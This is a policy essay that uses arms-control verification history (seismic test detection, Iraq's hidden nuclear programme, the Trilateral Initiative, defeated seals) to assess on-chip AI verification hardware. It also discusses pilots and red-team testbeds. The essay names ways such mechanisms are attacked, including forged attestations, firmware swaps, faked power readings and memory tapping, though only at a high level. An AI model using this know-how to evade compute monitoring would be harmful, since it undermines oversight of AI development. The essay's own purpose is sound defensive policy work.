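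American negotiators showed the data to the Soviet delegation the following week. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, soon wrote that the Soviets were very suspicious of American motives and that world opinion tended to see the move as an attempt to block a treaty. His letter is attached to Smith's *Note From Smith to Gray*. In London, the prime minister told Parliament that the new information threw doubt on the proposed system (Hansard, 1959).

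American physicists then theorized that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. A panel of American scientists thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. The Soviets were outraged, and asked why a country that wanted an agreement would pay people to find ways around it. Researchers who attack a chip's security while states are negotiating over it could face the same suspicion.

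Experts from both sides met again in late 1959 to examine the new data, and disagreed entirely along national lines, as Barth shows in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. The Americans thought that an explosion of *Y* kilotons had a seismic magnitude of:

*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

The Soviets left out some of the measurements and preferred:

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton explosion, the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so this difference greatly changes the number of earthquakes at least as strong as the explosion. The Americans calculated that there were about 25,000 a year, and the Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had orders to disagree. The data were uncertain enough for each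 side to find support for its government's position.

### How much the failure cost

The test ban negotiations survived the 1959 data, though they did not produce a complete ban. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which it thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons, with around 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. A month later the Soviets accepted the threshold and a joint research programme, but not the inspection quota. They also wanted both sides to stop smaller tests.

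Kennedy and Khrushchev moved closer on the number of inspections but never agreed. By the winter of 1962–63, Kennedy wanted eight to ten a year and Khrushchev offered two or three. In the summer of 1963 they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground.

The United States wanted inspections largely because some apparent earthquakes might be nuclear tests. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) puts the true number at roughly zero. If the negotiators had known this in 1963, the United States would have had much less reason to insist on inspections the Soviets were refusing.

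A complete ban might have failed anyway. The US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed steps towards one, and Kennedy probably lacked the votes in the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff demanded an extensive programme of underground tests in return for supporting even the limited treaty. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The monitoring dispute probably delayed a complete ban, but nobody can say by how much. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not open for signature until 1996.

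### The research that followed

The same failure greatly improved the science. In January 1959 a US panel led by Lloyd Berkner proposed several improvements, including larger groups of instruments at each station and small unmanned stations between the main ones. The U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* also calls for sample networks to be set up "without delay" to reveal design problems. Until then, American seismology had received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. The panel recommended about $18 million a year for instruments and research, and the government provided it.

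Much of the money went to Vela, a Defense Department programme. Its goals were to detect smaller explosions, identify them reliably and improve on-site inspection, according to the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, most of them outside the United States.

Seismologists soon found that the Geneva experts' chosen method, which relied on the direction of first movement, was very unreliable because background noise often hid the start of the signal. A better method compares the strength of the waves that travel through the Earth and the slower ones that travel along its surface. When the deep waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as strong as an explosion's. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the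 standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

The Geneva experts had therefore picked the wrong method, but their critics had been too pessimistic about the network, which no government ever built. Richards and Zavales estimate that if the stations had been built, monitoring would have been about ten times better than the United States was asking for in 1963. Analysts could have applied the new method to the stations' recordings, provided that the instruments picked up surface waves.

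This is the best historical evidence for deploying an imperfect system early, though it is easier to see in hindsight. In 1959 nobody knew that a better way to identify explosions was coming, and the next discovery could have been another way to hide them.

Better instruments did not end the arguments, partly because analysts had to calibrate them for places they could not visit. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Later research gave these formulas for the main test sites:

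- Nevada: *M* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- East Kazakhstan: *M* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have had a magnitude of about 6.1. Someone who applied the Nevada formula to it would have calculated a yield of about 470 kilotons and concluded that the Soviets were cheating. American analysts corrected for the difference between the sites, but for years they corrected too little, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

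Between 1982 and 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated how to verify compliance with this treaty and a related one. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that the talks produced new procedures and changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance, but also showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends.

A global network now monitors for nuclear tests. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, according to the CTBTO (2025), which runs the network, and 307 of these 337 facilities had been certified by February 2026. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. More than 2,000 nuclear tests took place before the 1996 test-ban treaty and fewer than a dozen since, as Floyd (2026) notes in *Less Testing Was a Choice. So Is the Future*.

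The treaty is still not in force because nine countries whose ratification it needs have not ratified it, so inspectors have no right to visit a suspicious site. The United States has recently accused China and Russia of very small tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) says the network detected nothing resembling a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, the date of one suspected explosion. But Floyd told reporters in April that his organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, Rudaw reports. The network is doing what its operators promised, but the disputed explosions are smaller than those they promised to detect.

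### Iraq's undeclared programme

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody has diverted it to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. According to the Washington Institute, Iraq was outwardly in full compliance with them until 1991.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War that year, inspectors found a large secret weapons programme. Early estimates put its cost at $5 billion, and later ones at twice that. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, David Kay, who led some of the inspections, thought the programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA was already inspecting.

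The IAEA wrote in 1992 that the press had speculated about secret work for years, but that no hard information had been available. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, inspectors uncovered the programme after national intelligence agencies told them where to look.

The main weakness was the scope of the inspections. A seal on a declared container can work perfectly while someone enriches uranium in a building inspectors never enter. Attestation has the same limit, since a genuine report from a declared chip gives no information about chips in an undeclared data centre.

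This failure was much worse than the one in 1959, because a state had deceived inspectors on a huge scale while safeguards were in operation. Yet governments did not give up on safeguards. In 1995 the members of the NPT extended it indefinitely. In May 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires countries that accept it to provide more information and access, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted*. For example, inspectors can visit undeclared sites at short notice and take environmental samples. More than 140 countries have since brought the protocol into force.

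Iraq was one reason for the reform, and North Korea added to the pressure for stronger inspection powers in 1993, when it refused a special inspection of discrepancies in its declaration.

The reform also had gaps. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Libya's secret programme became public only at the end of 2003, more than six years after the IAEA adopted the protocol. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, counts Iraq, South Africa and Libya as the IAEA's three great challenges between 1991 and 2004.

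### A warhead detector that nobody used

The Trilateral Initiative had almost the opposite history, because its technology worked but governments dropped it. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began designing a system to check plutonium the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. Ordinary safeguards did not suit this material, because its shape and composition were secret and detailed measurements could have revealed how to build a bomb.

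The solution was an information barrier. Inside a closed system, one detector measures gamma rays, which show whether the plutonium is the type that weapons use. Another counts neutrons, which helps show how much plutonium there is. A computer compares both results with agreed limits and displays only whether the object passed, so the inspector never sees the measurements.

*The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) reports that specialists from the three parties held 98 joint events over six years and made substantial progress. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer who worked on the project, thinks it proved that inspectors could verify even classified material without learning its secrets. In 2000, the NPT's members formally called on the parties to complete the initiative and put it into practice.

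By September 2002, new governments in Washington and Moscow had decided to end it. They called it a success and left each country to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but those negotiations never took place. Engineers continued to work on the measuring system and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

The initiative is better seen as evidence that careful development does not guarantee adoption than as a technical failure that destroyed trust. Nobody publicly broke the device, and no false reading embarrassed anyone. Governments that spend six years perfecting a verification chip could also find that the leaders who wanted it have left office. That is a real drawback of waiting, although a faster prototype might not have saved the initiative either, since neither government had committed to using one.

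Some of the work is still usable. In *Nuclear Disarmament*, Rockwood and Thomas Shea, who also worked on the project at the IAEA, write that the project's model legal agreement could be the basis for future ones.

The information barrier also raises a problem that chip designers would recognise, because a box that hides the measurements from the inspector could also hide a rigged result. The owner needs to be sure that the box leaks nothing, and the inspector needs to be sure that its results aren't rigged, so each wants control over the parts. Even a perfect box would leave some doubt about whether an object was a real warhead, because proving it could require opening the weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* calls the search for absolute confirmation "a fool's errand".

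### Seals that were easy to defeat

Inspectors put tamper-indicating seals on containers, cameras and doors to secure them without having to watch them all the time.

Roger Johnston and his colleagues tested such seals for many years, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne. An early paper, Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, covers 94 designs. The team eventually studied 244, according to Argonne's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*. The designs ranged from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. About 19% of them had a role in nuclear safeguards.

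DC Velocity's *it's in the way that you use it* reports that the researchers tested more than 200 seal designs and defeated all of them, many within two minutes and with ordinary materials. Advanced technology helped little, because electronic seals were often very easy to defeat. The times are for one well-practised person and exclude the work of inventing and rehearsing the attack, but a state would have the resources for that work and would need to do it only once for each design.

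The effect on inspectorates is harder to trace. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the IAEA and two US government departments asked the team for advice. The researchers said that a defeated seal does not mean the whole security programme has failed, and concluded that how people use a seal matters more than its type. The IAEA still uses seals, together with cameras and its own measurements of nuclear material.

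No treaty collapsed, but no public reform on the scale of the Additional Protocol followed either. The weakness of seals worried mostly specialists, so the inspectorates avoided a scandal, but few politicians demanded improvements.

### When failure led to improvement

| Case | Agreement in force? | Money to continue the work? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test detection, 1959 | No | Yes, from the US Defense Department | Much better science within ten years, but no complete ban until 1996 |
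| Safeguards in Iraq, 1991 | Yes | Yes, from the IAEA's members | Stronger inspection powers within six years |
| Plutonium measurement, 2002 | No | Some, for research | A prototype in 2009, never used |
| Seals, 1990s and 2000s | Yes | Yes | Advice to inspectorates, and continued use |

Iraq fits the idea that failure leads to improvement where an institution already exists. The IAEA had staff, a budget and members who needed the NPT to survive, so strengthening the inspections was easier than abandoning them. For safeguards after 1991, the damage to later designs (*d* in the formula for acting early) looks close to zero. It may even have been negative, because the scandal led governments to accept inspections they would previously have refused.

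Seals show that an institution and a budget are not enough. Someone with influence also has to care about the flaw.

The science also did not need a treaty to improve. The US Defense Department funded seismology in the 1960s because it wanted to know about Soviet tests whether or not there was a ban. Companies that buy confidential computing to protect their own secrets might play a similar role for AI verification hardware, and they will probably keep paying for repairs if treaty talks fail. But they mostly want protection against hackers and cloud staff, while the Defense Department wanted to observe the same explosions that a treaty would have banned.

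The 1959 case gives some support to the opposite worry, that failure delays agreement by years when states are still negotiating. The new data made the Soviets suspicious and gave American opponents of a ban a respectable argument. Part of the damage came about because the experts first announced a "workable and effective" system, and one side then withdrew the claim using data from its own tests. The retraction might have caused less suspicion if both sides had run more test explosions together before promising anything. When the United States later planned joint research with nuclear explosions, the two sides could not agree on safeguards against using them to develop weapons.

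For AI chips, this suggests that the harm from a failure depends partly on who is relying on the feature. If smugglers publicly defeated a location check used for export controls, the US government would have reasons to repair it, because the check would have an agency, a law and a budget to support it. No treaty on AI chips exists. If a mechanism failed while the United States and China were discussing one, either government could use the failure as a reason to leave the talks. A broken export-control feature might give them the same excuse.

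### How far four cases can be trusted

Only two of these cases, Iraq and the test ban talks, are good tests of whether a public failure discredits later designs. The Trilateral Initiative had no public technical failure, and the problems with seals had little political effect. Iraq and the test ban talks differ in much more than whether an institution existed. Iraq had just lost a war, and the UN Security Council had ordered it to admit inspectors. The test ban talks were between two rivals of similar strength, and neither could force the other to accept anything.

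The sample also leaves out failures that remain secret and negotiations that never began because everyone assumed verification was impossible. Including successes would change the overall assessment too. Research done before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles helped bring it about. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually made the treaty possible.

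### How a chip differs from a seismometer or a seal

Seismic waves cross borders, so the United States could record Soviet explosions from stations in other countries. The Soviet Union could not alter those recordings, though it could try to muffle a test. An on-chip mechanism, by contrast, sits in the Prover's building, on a machine that the Prover controls. A Verifier that depends on its attestation accepts roughly the arrangement that Western experts rejected in 1958. They refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion, because someone could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires.

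Seismic recordings also stay useful as methods improve. Seven stations outside the Soviet Union recorded its first underground test in October 1961. The test was not widely listed as the first until the 1980s, but analysts could still use the recordings then. But if a Prover has forged a chip's reports with a stolen key, no later method will recover what the chip was doing. Records from network taps are more like seismic recordings in this respect.

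A seal is cheap, and an inspector can replace a bad design at the next visit. A flawed seal does not harm its container, but a flawed verification circuit can slow down or expose the chip owner's work, and it stays in a chip that may have cost $30,000. Inspectors can also choose among hundreds of seal designs and combine several, whereas most of the world's advanced AI chips come from one company and share a few designs, so one successful attack on the chips would matter more.

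The most important difference between arms control and AI chips may be the time available to fix a failure. Seismologists needed about ten years to recover from the failure of 1959, and the IAEA took six years to adopt stronger inspections after the failure in Iraq. An AI chip may be in service for only about five years. Firmware fixes can arrive within months, but if a flaw required new silicon and the fix took as long as these reforms did, most of the faulty chips would be retired before it was ready.

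## Whether pilots and adversarial tests can mature the hardware without a mandate

The Geneva experts of 1958 promised a monitoring system before they had tested it enough. Instead of requiring verification hardware in AI chips now or simply waiting, governments could try it on a small scale and pay people to attack it. The value of this approach depends on what kind of test they run.

A pilot is a limited trial in real working conditions. It can show how often a mechanism raises false alarms, how much it disrupts normal work and whether organisations can agree to use it, but it reveals little about cheating if every participant is honest. A testbed is equipment kept for repeated experiments, so engineers can compare designs or attack the same design again after a repair. A red team is a group that attacks a system as a real adversary would and reports what it finds.

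A red team can prove that a design is broken but not that it is secure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a design has a serious flaw, and that each red-team exercise would find such a flaw half the time. After three exercises that find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 11%. If the team is weaker and each exercise would find the flaw only a tenth of the time, the chance falls only to 42%. Organisers could estimate a team's skill by secretly planting a few flaws and counting how many it finds.

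### A pilot that tested cooperation

The most complete results so far come from a pilot that included no attacks. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how they tested a model without Anthropic or the institute having to show the other its secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test.

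A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and data. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code. A protected H100 on Microsoft's cloud received the model and data over encrypted links, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but moving the data and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. Some participants wanted a simpler sign that they could trust the result, like the padlock in a web browser. Rival states would presumably take much longer to agree, so a treaty might need a list of tests that both sides approved in advance.

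The pilot does not show that the hardware is secure, because it could have run smoothly even while the server's owner was reading the protected data. It relied on AMD's protection for the server's main processor, which researchers defeated in 2025 by tapping the memory connection.

### Adversarial tests that are still plans

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project that would include attackers. Lucid, which sells verification technology, plans to put verification equipment on two servers, with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute that will keep using them for its normal work. The equipment should let an outsider check where the computing happens, how the owner uses the chips and which model is loaded.

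Several devices would check one another. A small controller would start before the server, verify the server's firmware, and sign readings of its power use. A programmable network card would limit and measure traffic without keeping its contents. Another device would compare the power and traffic measurements with the owner's signed list of jobs.

Lucid builds the system and fixes its flaws, while the institute decides how to attack it without showing Lucid the plan beforehand. The attacks will include swapping firmware, forging attestations, faking power readings and physical tampering. They will agree on publication rules before testing begins, and will publish failures as well as successes. The project is due to take 18 months. Lucid has not reported any results, and does not name the institute or the funder.

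Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computing from power use with an error of at most 10%, detect unauthorised movement of chips, and fix every serious flaw that the attackers find. The last target is easier to meet if the attackers are less skilled, because they will find fewer flaws. Meeting the 10% target would still let the operator of a cluster of 100,000 chips hide as much computing as 10,000 chips can do, if the error always went in the same direction.

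Lucid openly says that nobody has solved how to scale this up and that the system is not good enough for a treaty. But it has a commercial interest and chooses which claims to test, so it could favour those that suit its products. Independent attackers and a promise to publish reduce that risk but do not remove it.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, separates builders from attackers more strictly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offers £20 million for security software whose important properties have machine-checked proofs, and it bars any organisation from both building and attacking the software. Three to six building teams would get about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and a single red team would get £2 million to £3 million.

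Work would proceed in eight-week cycles. The builders would have six weeks to write and verify a component, the red team would have one week to attack it, and the last week would be for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The red team could watch the builders throughout and prepare its attacks early. Even so, the schedule to November 2027 allows at most eight weeks of dedicated attacks, which the red team would have to divide among several systems.

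ARIA's possible targets include the software that starts a machine and produces its attestations, which is very important for AI chips. The programme excludes physical side channels and tampering in the supply chain, so it would not test a chip against attacks by an owner with a laboratory. ARIA planned to start on 1 September 2026, but in mid-November it still expected to announce the winners "in the coming months". It was also still accepting new building teams, with a cut-off on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

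Researchers also want better ways to run such tests. In May 2026 the AI safety group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers in San Francisco. FAR.AI's *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists open questions, including what red-teaming methods and benchmarks the field needs and how to make systems fail in detectable ways. The meeting produced expert judgement rather than test results. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestation from chips in a hostile state's data centre is probably not enough by itself. Many of the methods are not ready for use at scale.

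The participants were more hopeful about proving which version of a model is running. Current methods can probably do this, and companies have their own reasons to want it, such as detecting whether an employee has tampered with a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. Such proofs could give verification hardware users before any treaty exists, although they would not show what else the owner's chips are doing.

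Off-chip devices are at a similar stage to Lucid's testbed. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes researchers' growing interest in small demonstrations that combine network taps with secure clusters for checking the results.

### What chip companies do now

These plans are unusual because, as Baker and colleagues found, chip companies rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024. That could reflect good internal testing, but it also suggests that few outsiders were examining the hardware or had enough access to do so.

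Since Baker and colleagues wrote, Nvidia has introduced a public programme that pays between $150 and $15,000 for a flaw. It covers only two software packages, which developers use to write and run programs on Nvidia's chips, and it excludes attacks that need physical access. The maximum payment is about half the price of an H100, so a researcher who destroyed one H100 while looking for a flaw would lose money even with the top reward.

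A separate programme covers all of Nvidia's products but pays researchers nothing. Nvidia again excludes physical attacks, and it forbids participants to publish their findings without its written permission. Intigriti, which runs both programmes, has also announced private reward schemes for Nvidia products. These may test the hardware in more depth, but a Verifier cannot rely on tests whose scope and results are secret.

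Outsiders find flaws even without large rewards. NVIDIA credits several of them with discoveries in 2026. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports on new research into attacks on the hardware that runs major AI models. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) cites exploits of chip memory, ways around server firmware and counterfeit chips as reasons to look below the software. The practice has therefore improved since 2025, but it still falls far short of a funded attempt to break a verification feature.

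### Gates before a mandate

Congress or the Commerce Department could require a mechanism only after it has passed specific tests. The table lists five proposed tests, each with a past failure that it would probably have exposed or limited.

| Gate | What has to happen | Past failure |
|---|---|---|
| Published threat model | Every supplier states which attacks its part should withstand, and the regulator compares this with the intended use | Nvidia's design aimed to stop interposers, but relied on Intel and AMD processors whose makers excluded physical attacks |
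| Funded attack period | Independent experts get design documents, chips to destroy and the right to publish | AMD protected its microcode updates with an example key from a government publication |
| Repair drill | The manufacturer fixes a planted flaw while some owners try to keep the old firmware | AMD's microcode repair took months to reach everyone, and one company released it early |
| Working trial | Honest owners use the mechanism, and some sell their chips to other companies | Many British smart meters lost their smart functions when customers changed supplier |
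| Withdrawal plan | The regulator names who can suspend the mechanism, how fast, and what replaces it | Shops could keep using Wi-Fi's broken encryption for almost nine years |

The threat model has to be defined before the attacks begin, because otherwise a manufacturer can declare any successful attack out of scope. Open designs would also help. Ansari reports that flexHEG's designers recommend building its security processor from open-source parts, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, so that outsiders can audit them.

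The attack period should be long and well funded, since even an expensive test costs far less than replacing chips. Replacing a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $4.7 billion, so a $10 million test would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of having to replace one such cluster by about 0.2 percentage points.

For new circuits, the attacks should begin on the design files, before the factory makes any chips. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that flaws introduced before manufacture can stay undetected until chips are in use, and it surveys ways for AI to help at this stage, from listing what needs protection to writing the tests. A second round of attacks would have to use finished chips, because a design file cannot show how well a real chip resists a probe or a laser.

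The repair drill should measure how quickly the patch spreads and how quickly the Verifier can tell patched chips from unpatched ones. A reasonable standard might be that 95% of chips are patched within 30 days and that no unpatched chip can pass as a patched one. AMD's Milan processors would fail the second requirement because their root secret has leaked.

A pilot that tests reliability needs many more chips than an adversarial test does. Suppose a compliant chip wrongly fails its check once in every 10,000 days of use. Lucid's 16 chips would probably produce one false alarm or none in 18 months, but 100,000 chips would produce about ten every day. Nvidia could supply better figures from Fleet Intelligence.

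Regulators should set the pass marks before testing starts, and neither the manufacturer nor a company selling verification should decide whether the mechanism has passed. They should also require more testing for more permanent mechanisms. A location check that owners can delete might need only a few months of adversarial testing and a short trial. A circuit that can slow or disable a chip should pass every stage of testing, and might still be unacceptable because of who would control it.

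### Where voluntary testing falls short

No affordable pilot can replicate an attack by a state that employs hundreds of specialists for years. ARIA's whole red-team budget would pay for a small fraction of that effort. Giving the red team the design documents partly makes up for the difference, because the team can then skip work that a state would have to do. If a small team breaks a mechanism cheaply, a state certainly can too, and that is enough to reject the mechanism for a treaty without a larger test. If the team fails, the mechanism may be good enough to use against smugglers, but its strength against a state remains uncertain.

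Baker and colleagues suggest that intelligence agencies could do some of the red teaming, which would make the tests more like real attacks. But an agency that found a flaw in hardware its rivals used would have a reason to keep it secret. A treaty would need each side's experts to run their own attacks, and each side might still withhold some of the flaws it found.

Pilots also take time. If an 18-month pilot began the day the Chip Security Act took effect, it would end six months after the one-year deadline that Rehman quotes for the first mechanisms, but still in time for the Act's first assessment of stronger mechanisms. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept tripling every year, it would grow about fivefold during the pilot. Inspections and simple software checks could cover some of the chips while testing continued.

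Another risk is that industry would keep asking for one more test. Regulators could prevent this by setting a decision date at the start. On that date they would have to adopt the mechanism, reject it, or explain publicly which gate it had failed and how long a repair should take.

Companies might not join pilots or adversarial tests unless they are required to. *AI Integrity* (2026), which concerns hidden tampering with AI models, not chips, proposes that the US government begin with red-team exercises at one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in the second year. Starting with volunteers works less well for chips, because Nvidia has so much of the market that its refusal would leave out most of the important hardware.

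Without Nvidia's permission, testers can buy its chips, attack them and put monitoring devices around them, as Lucid plans to do. But they cannot easily get Nvidia's design files or signing keys, so they could miss flaws that its engineers would recognise, and they could not run a full repair drill. Governments and large cloud companies could ask Nvidia to cooperate with testers as a condition of buying its chips.

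If that failed, Congress could require manufacturers to supply chips, documents and engineers for independent tests without requiring anyone to use the mechanism. This would still be a mandate, and companies would worry about their trade secrets. But Congress could repeal it later without leaving untested circuits in data centres.
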